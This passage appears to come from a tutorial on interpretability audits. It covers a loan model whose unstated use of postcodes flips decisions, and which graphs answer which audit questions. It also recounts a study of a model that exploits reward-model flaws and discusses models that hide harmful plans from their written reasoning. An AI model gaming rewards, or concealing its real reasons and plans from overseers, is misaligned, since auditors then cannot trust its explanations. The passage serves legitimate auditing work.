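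**A path runs from the postcode tokens to the decision.** Every token in the application has a path to the decision, even in a model that ignores postcodes, so this path shows only that the postcode could influence the decision.

**A circuit without the postcode reproduces 95% of the average score.** The score here is the margin by which the full model's decision beats the alternative. Suppose the margin is 4.0 for every application. Two very different circuits could have an average of 3.8:

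| | 960 applications | Other 40 applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit with a small loss everywhere | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Circuit with a large loss on a few | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

A negative margin means that the circuit makes the opposite decision from the full model. One circuit agrees with the full model on every applicant, while the other disagrees on 40. The average therefore supports the claim that most of the score doesn't require the postcode, but the auditor needs the individual results to find out whether any applicant's decision requires it.

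**Changing only the postcode flips 40 of the 1,000 decisions.** This is the strongest evidence in the audit. The model is deterministic, so the postcode change caused all 40 flips. If the 1,000 applications are a random sample, the same kind of change would probably flip between 3% and 5% of decisions across all applications. Other replacement postcodes might flip other decisions, so 40 is the minimum number of decisions in the sample that depend on postcode.

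The four findings are consistent with each other. Together they show that the model uses the postcode in at least some decisions, although the reasons it gives don't mention the postcode and most of its average score doesn't depend on it. They don't show that the model is hiding anything.

The auditor can learn more from the direction of the 40 flips. If moving applicants to poorer areas nearly always turns approvals into refusals, that suggests a systematic bias. If the flips go both ways equally often, the model may just be unstable. The auditor could test this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the application number, and checking whether decisions flip as often.

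The auditor can also change the postcode while keeping the original written reasons. Suppose only 10 decisions still flip. In the other 30, the postcode affects the decision by changing what the model writes, for instance by making it describe the same income as "modest" instead of "steady". The written reasons do affect these decisions, and a test with inserted mistakes would confirm this, but they don't mention the postcode that shaped them.

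### Interpretability claims in system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. If a card cites interpretability evidence, a reader can tell which graph the evidence concerns by checking what the researchers measured. Lindsey and colleagues' study of the model from Marks and colleagues contains several kinds of evidence that a card's claims could rest on.

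A feature for reward-model flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. This shows that the model represents something related to the flaws during dialogues. The result doesn't establish an arrow in any graph, because an active feature may have no effect on the answer.

They also traced paths from such features to a verse that the model tended to add to its poems. Those paths belong to the attribution graph of a replacement model. When they suppressed the features in the original model, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. This supports a causal claim about the original model, at least for that prompt.

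A card might instead report that features for deception stayed inactive during a test. This rules out activity only in the features that the researchers had found and labelled correctly, since the model could represent deception in some other way. If a card reports that the model's written reasoning contained no sign of a harmful plan, that is evidence about the text. It would be evidence about the computation too only if tests showed that the model couldn't carry out such a plan without writing about it.

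### Which graph answers which question

| Audit question | Graph | Method | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the stated reasons justify the answer? | Reasoning graph | Check whether the premises support each conclusion | The model may have got the answer another way |
| Could this part of the prompt affect the answer? | Computation graph | Follow the arrows in the code | The actual effect may be zero |
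| Does the postcode change decisions? | Causal model with only the input and the decision as variables | Change only the postcode | Other postcodes, and clues such as street names, may have different effects |
| Does the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Causal model that includes the written text | Change the steps and let the model continue | The model may also use reasoning it doesn't write down |
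| Which components produce this behaviour? | Circuit within the computation graph | Ablate components and check individual results as well as the average | Other circuits may do equally well |
| Which features contributed to this answer? | Attribution graph | Trace the paths, then intervene on the original model | The replacement model may work differently, and the graph may omit important causes |
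| Does the model find the state before the capital? | Causal model of the internals | Swap the state's representation between prompts, including new ones | A shortcut may work alongside it |
| Is this written step likely to be wrong? | Summary statistics of an attribution graph | Train a classifier on labelled steps | It may raise many false alarms and fail on new tasks |
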